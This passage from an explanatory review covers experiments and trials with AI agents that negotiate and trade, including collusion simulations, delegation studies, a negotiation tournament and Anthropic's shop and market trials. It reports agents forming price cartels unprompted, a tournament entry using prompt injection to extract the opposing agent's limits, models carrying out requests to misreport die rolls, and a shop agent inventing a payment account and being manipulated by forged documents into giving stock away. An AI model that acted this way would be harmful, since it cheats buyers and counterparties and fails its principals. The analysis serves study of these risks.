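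Other simulations have also found collusion. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work that showed it between two agents. The online post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which sellers could chat with one another. They set minimum prices and took turns at the profitable trades, though nobody had told them to. The post scored each game for how illegal the conduct looked. Scores reached 7 or more in 75 percent of games with Grok 4, 47 percent with Mistral Medium 3 and 32 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning. These percentages measure how often agents behaved like a cartel, but not how much the cartel cost buyers.

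The wording of an agent's goal may contribute to collusion. Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, reports that a Claude agent formed a price cartel when told to maximise profits at all costs. Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, also attributes the tendency to agents pursuing rewards. Anthropic emphasises that copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same unusual file label.

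These explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents' similarity is the cause, a market with agents from several companies should be more competitive. If the pursuit of profit is enough, mixing them won't help, because any capable agent can work out that a price war is bad for its owner. Researchers could test this by comparing prices in markets with one model and with several, under the same instructions. Until somebody does this at scale, regulators shouldn't assume that having several providers will protect customers.

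Giving the shop owners better control of their agents would not solve the problem either, since an owner who read every message might be delighted with the result. The customers who pay $60 instead of a price closer to $40 have no say over any of the agents' mandates.

### Wishes supplied in advance

In all these simulations, the researchers decided what the principal wanted and put it in the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent a budget, Liang and Xu gave it a formula for profit, and Bansal and colleagues gave it a list of requirements and an average price for the food. This made it possible to measure bargaining skill by itself, but it left out one of the hardest parts of acting for somebody, which is finding out what they want.

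Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", an instruction that leaves out the size, budget and date. A simulation that specified all three would mostly test whether the agent can follow a list.

A simulation that leaves out the buyer's own experience of the purchase can record a loss as a gain. Suppose an agent pays $45 for a bicycle on behalf of someone whose instructions value it at $80. The simulation records a gain of $35. A real buyer might find that she can't carry the bicycle up the stairs to her flat, so it is worth only $30 to her. She has lost $15, even though the agent haggled well and obeyed every instruction. If a second agent had paid $60 for a lighter bicycle that really was worth $80 to her, she would have gained $20, but a ranking by price would still put the first agent ahead.

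Simulated principals are also unusually good supervisors. Liu's simulated principal answers every request at once, always correctly identifies which documents may be shared, and never approves a bad deal because it is bored. Real people write vague instructions, change their minds and sometimes don't answer, and the quality of their instructions can affect the deal as much as the choice of model.

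## Experiments with people who instruct or use an agent

Researchers have begun to measure how deals change when real people decide how much to delegate to an agent and write its instructions. They are also measuring whether people cheat more when an agent does the cheating for them.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in 81 groups of three. Players valued each colour differently and knew only their own values. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The researchers measured a group's surplus as a share of the most it could have gained if everyone's values had been public.

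Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- The *delegate* chose the move and made it. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI help, and they couldn't see whether others did. Nobody told them that the model traded well. In simulated games among copies of itself, it had reached 59.5 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7 percent for groups of people without AI.

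After the last game, the researchers asked the players which kind of help they would choose if they played again. Of the players, 44 percent chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted no help. One player who chose the adviser liked still having "full control".

The results went in the opposite direction. The table shows how much each kind of help changed a group's surplus, in percentage points of the possible surplus, compared with groups that had no AI.

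| Help available | Change in group surplus | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
| Coach | +2.6 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the delegate's uncorrected p-value meets that threshold. But making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one will meet it by luck. After a correction for this, the delegate's p-value is 0.10, so the result is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it is fairly large, about 16 percent more surplus than people achieved by themselves.

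The estimates for individual players restate the group result, so they add no evidence for it, although Zhu, Thain and colleagues find the matching pattern encouraging. Access to the delegate raised a player's surplus by 2.8 points, which is the group gain of 8.4 points divided by three players. Adjusting for people who never used the delegate to make a proposal raises the estimate to 4.3 points, which is 2.8 divided by 0.646, the share of players who did.

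The comparison groups also came from an earlier experiment by Qian, Zhu and their co-authors (2026), with 216 people. It had the same recruitment, pay and rules, but different players and dates. The researchers randomized only the order in which the new groups got the three kinds of help. Comparing the delegate directly with the adviser would therefore have been a cleaner test than comparing each with the older groups.

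Another reason for caution is that groups with access to the delegate reached about 62 percent of the possible surplus, more than the model achieved when it took every player's place. Yet players used the delegate for fewer than half of their proposals. People and agents may trade better together than agents do alone, or the difference may be due to chance.

### How much the human filter explains

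Since the model was the same in all three games, Zhu, Thain and colleagues looked at what people did with its suggestions. They describe a *human filter* between the model's proposal and the one the other players receive. When players asked the adviser for a proposal, they changed it 29 percent of the time, and they shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it. About 30 percent of the people who consulted the coach changed their offer afterwards. When coach users were deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96 percent of the time. The delegate's proposals went to the other players unchanged.

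People interfered, and the trades they proposed themselves tended to create less surplus. But the researchers' count of accepted trades shows that the filter can't explain most of the difference between the adviser and the delegate.

| Accepted trades | Adviser games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed with AI | 158, creating 3.20 each | 160, creating 3.29 each |
| Proposed by a person alone | 157, creating 2.68 each | 186, creating 3.11 each |

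Trades in the delegate games created about 179 more units of surplus than those in the adviser games. About 158 units of that difference came from trades that people proposed without any AI, so edits to the adviser's suggestions directly caused little of it. People used the adviser for 55 percent of their proposals and the delegate for 49 percent, so they did not bypass the adviser more often.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everyone, including people who never used it. Those people earned an average of 21.8 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 20.1 percent for people who used the delegate and 17.9 percent for players in the older groups. But the adviser games had almost as many good AI trades and no such benefit. The researchers acknowledge that strong bargainers may have kept trading for themselves when the only alternative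 was to hand over the move entirely, which would make the unaided trades look better. That is plausible, but it would only change who proposed the good trades and wouldn't explain why the group as a whole gained more.

Time pressure may explain some of the players' apparent stubbornness. The model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, more than a sixth of the 60 seconds allowed for a turn. Players with the adviser had to wait for the suggestion, read it and decide before time ran out, while the delegate moved without needing their decision. A repeat of the experiment could stop the clock while the model works.

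The order of the games could also have affected the results. Someone who began with the delegate might have learned from its trades and copied them later, which would make the adviser look better than it was. The researchers found no overall difference between first, second and third games, but they had too few groups to test each order separately.

Preferring the adviser also may not have been a mistake. If the estimates are right, choosing it over the delegate would have cost a player roughly 60 cents of a bonus that averaged $4.50. Players didn't know this, because nobody had told them how well the model traded. People who can't judge an agent's ability have good reason to prefer one they can overrule to one they can't stop. Zhu, Thain and colleagues favour a different explanation, *algorithm aversion*, which is a reluctance to rely on software even when it does better than people. Researchers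 could test the two explanations by showing players the agent's record before they choose. Overconfidence seems an unlikely cause, since the people who wanted no help had the least confidence in their own play.

The researchers also argue that people's cautious, even swaps may preserve trust, which a measure of short-term surplus would miss. The experiment didn't measure this effect. It could matter between colleagues who share a budget every year, but it is less plausible between strangers who interacted for less than an hour and appeared to one another as cartoon animals.

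One proposal from Zhu, Thain and colleagues is a *veto window*, in which the agent would show its next move and make it after a short delay unless the user objected. Unlike the usual approval step, this wouldn't require an answer, so a busy bicycle buyer wouldn't lose a good deal by failing to respond, but a bad deal would also go through. They have not tested the idea, and they warn that some users may still feel they have to check every move.

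### Instructions that carry their writer's abilities

The players in the chip game didn't write the agents' instructions. When people do write them, the results might vary less than in ordinary haggling, because the same model would negotiate for both shy and forceful people. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with the sale of a used Toyota.

The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Each participant wrote separate instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent. The instructions had to work for a range of prices and cars. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000, so splitting the surplus evenly in both roles paid $2. Other participants negotiated over the same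 car themselves.

The differences between people persisted, and the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people haggling directly. Bronevetsky (2026) adds in *Agentic Interactions*, his notes on a talk by Imas, that the people most often settled on an even split, while the agents' results varied widely.

Some variation in the agents' results was inevitable, because language models give varying answers to identical instructions. But the wording of the instructions accounted for 63 percent of the variation. The personal characteristics that Imas and colleagues measured accounted for about 17 percent. These figures overlap, because a person's characteristics affect what she writes, so adding them together would count some of the variation twice.

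Gender predicted results both when people haggled and when their agents did, but Bronevetsky notes that the gap ran in opposite directions. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so any gender gap in their results had to come from the instructions themselves. How well someone haggles face to face may therefore not predict how well they do with an agent.

The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims *machine fluency*, and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Everyone in the experiment wanted as much money as possible, so a worse result didn't reflect a different taste in cars. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference. This is compatible with the simulations in which stronger models beat weaker ones, because an upgrade on both sides needn't give either an advantage.

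It is less certain how long this inequality would last. Anyone can copy a good set of instructions in seconds, whereas learning to haggle well takes years. A provider could also write instructions for all its customers, which would help the least fluent most. The provider would then decide how hard its customers bargain, and many of them would never look at the setting. In Project Deal, Claude wrote each agent's instructions from a short interview, and Anthropic found that what people asked for had only a weak effect. People who write and test a whole strategy probably shape their agents more than people who answer a few questions.

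### What won a negotiation tournament

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of which instructions work. They ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents, all based on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. Entrants practised on sales of a lamp and a table. In the final, every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair's price, a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The version later published in a journal covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where several of the researchers work.

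In the chair sale, agents could only divide a surplus, but in the tenancy and job-offer negotiations they could also increase it. Suppose a tenant cares mostly about moving in early and a landlord about a long lease. If each gives way on what matters less to them, both do better than if they meet halfway on everything. The researchers therefore scored agents on the value they won for themselves and the total value they created. They also scored how quickly the agents reached agreement and how satisfied the other side, another AI agent, reported being in a questionnaire. These satisfaction ratings correlated moderately with those of people who negotiated against the same agents (r = 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

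Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions thanked their counterparts more and used more tentative phrasing. They reached more deals in all the scenarios, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they also won more value for themselves overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agents won less than the cold ones. The dominant agents won more in the deals they made, but created less value in total.

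Suppose a warm agent gains $18 per deal and closes 90 percent of its negotiations, while a tough one gains $22 and closes 70 percent. The warm agent averages $16.20 per negotiation and the tough one $15.40. If the tough agent closed 80 percent, it would average $17.60, more than the warm one. The right tone therefore depends on what the principal loses when talks fail. A tough agent is less risky for a buyer who has another bicycle available than for a tenant who has to move out on Friday.

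This evidence has a weakness, because nobody assigned the tone at random. People who tell an agent to be friendly may also write clearer instructions, and that clarity could produce the results attributed to warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues could test this by adding one friendly paragraph to otherwise identical instructions.

The entry "Inject+Voss" won more value for itself than any other agent by using *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in a message so that the other side's model follows them. It first made the opposing agent reveal what it would be willing to offer. Whenever that agent then proposed something worse, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. In the bicycle sale, the seller's agent might disclose that it would take $40 and then face the same question every time it asked for more. The entry ranked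 in the bottom 4 percent for the other side's satisfaction, which severely lowered its overall score. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations.

The best all-round entry told its agent to prepare before saying anything by working out its role and priorities, the value of each item, its acceptable prices and walk-away point, the other side's likely aims, and finally a strategy. It also told the agent to keep this analysis secret. The agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and beat 99 percent of the entries on value created, 93 percent on value won and 97 percent on the other side's satisfaction. Newer models often reason at length without being told to, so these instructions may help them less than they helped GPT-4o-mini.

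Which entry is best depends on what the principal cares about. The injection attack won the most value, and someone selling one bicycle to a stranger may not mind that it leaves the counterparty unhappy. A shop that depends on returning customers would choose the entry that relied on preparation. Whichever entry a buyer picks, she also needs protection against other people's injections. The all-round winner had some protection because its author thought to include it, but most bicycle buyers wouldn't know to ask for it.

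### Vague goals and dishonest reports

People can get an agent to behave badly without explicitly telling it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. In one version, they wrote rules for what to report after each possible roll. In another, they chose the examples the machine would learn from, which ranged from honest to dishonest reports. In the last, they set a dial that ran from accuracy to profit.

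About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75 percent when they wrote rules, and only 12 to 16 percent when they used the dial. When they used examples, the rate of honesty was between those for the rules and the dial. Requests for cheating rose whether people had to use the machine or could choose to, so the result doesn't depend on dishonest people choosing to delegate.

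To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". With the dial, she only has to ask for profit, and the machine misreports the roll to get it. Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer instruction makes cheating easier on the conscience. Some participants may instead have taken a dial marked "profit" as a sign that the researchers considered profit a legitimate aim. But bicycle sellers will see similar settings in commercial products and could draw the same conclusion.

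In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating than they asked of other people. The agents' responses differed more than the instructions did. Most human agents did not carry out requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models usually did. The same contrast appeared in a task about reporting income for tax. Prohibiting the specific kind of misreporting reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat, but usually didn't eliminate it. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

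An employee who refuses an instruction may be the counterparty's only protection against a dishonest principal, even though agents are usually judged from the principal's point of view, which makes refusal a delegation problem. A model that does whatever its user asks removes that protection, and a vague instruction lets the user avoid noticing that she has asked for something dishonest.

### The cost of keeping control and the cost of giving it up

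In the chip game, groups may have gained about 8 percentage points of surplus when people could hand over whole moves to an agent. In the die-roll task, handing over everything except a general goal cut honesty by about 80 points. The two figures aren't comparable, because the chip game measured only gains from trade and the die-roll task involved no bargaining. But both results suggest that it matters which decisions a person keeps, as well as how many.

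A seller could let an agent negotiate for her and still be responsible for what it tells buyers about the goods. Suppose her bicycle has a cracked frame. Before listing it, the agent could ask her whether the frame is damaged, then pass her answer on to every buyer. The question takes ten seconds and doesn't delay any offers. To deceive a buyer, she would have to lie explicitly, as people had to if they wanted to cheat when writing rules for the die-roll machine. A quarter of them cheated anyway, so the question would deter only some sellers. The tournament is another reason not to expect too much from explicit instructions, since the entrant who gave the most precise orders for extracting secrets knew what they were for.

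Poor instructions make responsibility harder to assign. A seller with little skill at instructing agents might write "get the best price you can" without intending any deception, while another writes the same words hoping the agent will hide a crack in the frame. If both agents tell the buyer that the frame is sound, the written instructions won't show him which seller meant to deceive him.

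## Trials with real goods and money

The Toyota, the chair and the coloured chips in these experiments were simulated, so nobody had to keep what an agent bought. Anthropic has also run trials in which its Claude models traded real goods that people then took home.

### Four copies of one market

For Project Deal, in December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office as volunteers and gave each of them $100 to trade with. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then took turns in random order on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal without anyone's approval.

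Anthropic ran four copies of this market with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, meeting to hand over the goods. Its agents had made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

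Comparing the copies shows how the same person would have done with a different agent, which an ordinary market can't show. Haiku was assigned at random, so the differences are unlikely to come from one group having better things to sell.

| Measure | Advantage of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
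| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Across all four markets, the mean price was $20.05, so the better agent was worth about 13 percent of that price to a seller and 12 percent to a buyer. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's, but in Project Deal the two mattered about equally.

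The advantage could be larger as a share of the surplus. If a lamp sells for $20, but its owner would have accepted $14 and the buyer would have paid $26, the surplus is $12. An extra $2.68 is 22 percent of that.

The number of deals may matter as much as the prices. People averaged between five and six deals per market, so two more is a large difference. Some of that difference probably arose because Opus agents won trading partners that Haiku agents would otherwise have had. If Haiku agents had just failed to trade, the mixed markets should have had noticeably fewer deals than the all-Opus ones. But the market that counted, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. This is weak evidence, since one of those three was also all-Opus. If the explanation is right, giving everyone Opus would remove the disadvantage without creating many more trades.

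Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The two averages cover different goods, so this $5.55 gap is a weaker guide than the smaller price effects in the table, which come from comparing the same items across markets. Those effects still include only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would make their haggling look more effective than it was.

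The percentages probably wouldn't apply to expensive goods. On a $20,000 car, 13 percent is $2,600, about two-thirds of the surplus in the Toyota sale that Imas and colleagues set up. Car prices are easy to look up, but few people know what a colleague's lab-grown ruby is worth. An Opus agent asked $60 for that ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for it and settled for $35.

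### Whether the losers noticed

Anthropic wrote that people with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, a claim The Decoder repeated in the headline of *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The evidence that they didn't notice is weaker than the evidence for the price gap.

Before revealing which of the four markets counted, Anthropic showed people what their agents had bought and sold in each and asked them to rank the results. Twenty-eight people had been given Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them ranked their Opus results higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If they had all ranked the two at random, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 35 percent of the time (two-sided sign test), so the ranking is no evidence that people could tell the difference.

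It is also poor evidence that they couldn't. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 percent of people truly preferring their Opus results. The test would have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05 only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Even if 70 percent of people really did, a sample of 28 would miss that threshold almost half the time.

People also ranked the bundles of goods they got rather than how well the agents bargained. Someone might prefer the market where she got a keyboard she needed to the one where she got a cheap lamp, even if the agent in the second market bargained better.

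The fairness ratings, which averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, are less conclusive than they look. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, so 4 is the fairest score. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* misread the scale when it took the scores to mean that the agents struggled to get especially good deals. Still, an average near 4 can hide unfair deals. If the two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, a deal that cheats the buyer and one that equally cheats the seller average out to 4. Opus agents could then have overcharged as sellers and underpaid as buyers without changing the average.

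A price difference of 12 or 13 percent was therefore too small to show up reliably in the opinions of a few dozen people, even though they saw all four results. Real customers, who see only one result, would be less likely to notice. A more direct test would tell people that one of their agents had been weaker and ask them which one.

### Tone, price limits and invented details

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference shrank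 to about $1 and was not statistically significant, and buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining saved no money.

This result applies only to instructions about tone. An asking price is also an instruction, and people who set higher ones got more money, although their goods may also have been better. The agents do seem to have followed instructions about style, since one whose owner wanted an exasperated cowboy kept up the act from the first listing to the final deal. There may have been little to gain from a harsher tone when colleagues were trading $12 items.

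The agents sometimes made up details that their principals had not given them. One agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects the model was playing the part of a person writing online. The false excuse did no harm, and the day out went ahead. But if an agent selling a bicycle invented a recent brake repair, the buyer would reasonably think the owner had made the claim, when the owner might never have seen it.

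Most participants said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for an agent like this. They had volunteered for the trial and received $100 for it, so fewer people would probably pay in an ordinary market.

### Swapping books

Project Deal measured prices well, but it was harder to tell how much people valued what they got. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel that used books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal.

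The agents put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as the people they represented. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with an average of 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the wrong one almost four times in ten.

When two such agents trade, their errors combine. Suppose each agent agrees to a swap only if it predicts that its principal would prefer the other book, and each is right 61 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both people then gain in about 37 percent of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48 percent, and both lose in 15 percent. With perfect information, both would gain every time. Real agents could do better by trading only when they were fairly sure, and many of their mistakes may involve books the person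 likes about equally.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were in the market, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The re-runs make it easier to separate the effect of a model from luck, but they reuse the same people's tastes, so they are weak evidence of how a different group of readers would fare. Anthropic wrote the alternative instructions itself, so participants had no chance to show how well they could instruct agents. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Imas and colleagues that people differ widely in that skill.

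A stronger model might therefore help someone win a negotiation over a novel without making her more likely to enjoy it. If the main problem is lack of information, another five minutes of conversation could help her more than a better agent would. The extra conversation would take time but no money, so people with cheap agents could benefit as much as people with expensive ones.

### A shop that could not refuse a discount

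Agents in these markets dealt only with other Claude agents. In Project Vend, the customers were people, and many of them wanted to see what they could get away with.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as its wholesaler.

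Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

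Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount. On a snack that a shop buys for $2 and sells for $2.50, the discount turns a profit of 50 cents into a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee pointed out that about 99 percent of the customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An owner therefore can't assume that a correction made in conversation will last, even if the agent agrees with it.

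The agent's behaviour could also change without any instruction. On 1 April 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later returned to normal. Anthropic does not know exactly what caused this behaviour or how the agent recovered.

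### Better tools and a second agent in charge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's next phase, in which it did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a person before making a purchase. Weeks with losses became rare, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London.

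Anthropic thinks that mandatory procedures were among the most useful changes. Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of the procedures can't be isolated because the models, tools and other instructions also changed, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

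The company also tried having another agent, called Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius as chief executive. It set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed Seymour's approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of giveaways halved. But Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it as discounts do, and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic admits that the business may therefore have become profitable despite Seymour's supervision.

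Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. An approval step adds little protection if the approver accepts the same false claims as the agent requesting approval. Clothius, an agent that Anthropic added to design and sell custom clothing, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

People still had to intervene when the agents made, or nearly made, commitments that nobody had authorised. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted and announced that a member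 of staff had become the actual chief executive. Better price data wouldn't have prevented these mistakes. Claudius stopped because somebody who knew better was reading the chat.

### The shop in a newsroom

After its staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic wanted a tougher test in a place it didn't control, so it lent a vending machine to *The Wall Street Journal*. The technology columnist Joanna Stern ran the trial there and discussed it in WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the trial lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could on its own spend up to $80 per purchase.

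In Stern's account, which To Vima carried, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that journalists had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish. Another journalist told Claudius that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing somebody's identity in the chat. As FlowingData quotes the story, he demanded that it "stop charging for goods", and every price fell to zero.

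The journalists tested the setups from both phases, and Seymour, the chief executive, failed to protect the shop. In an official-looking document, the company's board had supposedly suspended all profit-making sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions. Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

The spending limit did little to prevent these losses, because it restricted what Claudius could buy but not what it could give away. A minimum price set in the checkout software would have worked better. Kasbah's agents had such a minimum in 1996, and a story about a board meeting could not have changed it. But somebody would have had to set a minimum for each product, and Claudius would have needed permission to sell stale crisps for less.

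In July 2026, PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) still cited the newsroom's giveaways as a warning. The giveaways are a good reason not to let an easily persuaded agent control prices, but they are weak evidence of how newer agents would behave, because Claudius ran on 2025 models and Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation.

### Colleagues as customers

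The newsroom trial suggests that a friendly setting can make an agent look much more capable than it is. Claudius's results improved while Anthropic's staff lost interest in fooling it, then collapsed within days when journalists tried hard to fool it. In Project Deal, Anthropic didn't set up the market to be especially competitive or adversarial, and the two sides were colleagues who would see each other the next day. One participant told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

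It is hard to say how the quality gap would change among strangers. Colleagues may bargain less hard with each other, leaving less for a better agent to win, so the gap could be wider in an ordinary market. It would probably also widen if weaker models were easier to trick. But if a hidden command fooled Opus as easily as Haiku, paying for Opus would give little protection.

The low stakes probably affected how much control people wanted. A ten-minute interview and no approval step are reasonable for a $12 purchase, since checking each deal could waste more time than a mistake would. Someone renting a flat would explain her wishes at greater length and insist on seeing the lease. Project Deal doesn't show whether people would accept as little control over a decision like that.

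All the agents in these trials were also Anthropic's Claude models, so the capability gap between Opus and Haiku may not predict what happens between rival companies' agents, where Liang and Xu found that capability predicted outcomes poorly. No provider in Project Deal earned a commission, and no seller was a firm with records of thousands of earlier negotiations. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was still very uncertain how interactions between agents would look at scale.

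The shortage of information in Project Swap is less likely to be unique to these trials, because it didn't depend on people being polite or on the sums of money being small. Anthropic's employees were also probably better than most people at explaining to Claude what they wanted.

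## Agents already buying and negotiating for consumers and firms

In Anthropic's markets, both sides had an agent that haggled. In business, mostly large firms use software to haggle, usually with small suppliers. The shopping agents now available to consumers generally pay the shop's set price, so any bargaining power they add has to come from comparing shops.

### Walmart and its smallest suppliers

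Walmart buys from more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20 percent of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring enough human buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart licensed negotiating software from Pactum in 2019 and, after a delay during the pandemic, began a pilot in Canada in January 2021. DeWitt ran the project at Walmart, so the article is partly the company's account of its own success.

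The software was a chatbot that exchanged text messages with a person at each supplier. According to *Understanding Walmart’s Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a summary of the article, Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers, its legal team checked the script, and the company decided in advance which trade-offs it would accept. Because the chatbot worked from a script, a supplier probably couldn't have talked it past its limits the way journalists did with Claudius.

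Walmart invited 100 suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot and hoped to reach agreement with 20 percent of them. It reached agreement with 64 percent, in an average of 11 days, according to results quoted in Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023). Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

A longer payment term can cost the supplier more than the buyer gains. Suppose Walmart pays a $100,000 bill ten days later. If it can borrow at 5 percent a year, the delay saves it about $137. A small supplier that borrows at 12 percent loses about $329. Both would do better if Walmart paid on the original date and got a $200 discount instead. A chatbot can find that deal only if it is among the permitted trade-offs, which Walmart chose in the pilot.

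The results show that suppliers will make deals with a chatbot, but not how well it bargained, because they include no comparison with a human buyer or with a plain letter asking for 1.5 percent off. The share that agreed also depends on which suppliers are counted. ASCM, a professional association for supply chain managers, describes the 64 percent as a share of *participating* suppliers, and gives later figures of 68 percent agreement and 3 percent savings. Pactum, in *Capture savings*, claims that 63 percent of the suppliers it contacts start a negotiation. If 68 percent of those reached a deal, that would be only 43 percent of the suppliers contacted. These figures cover different groups, but they show how much higher a success rate can be when it leaves out suppliers who never replied.

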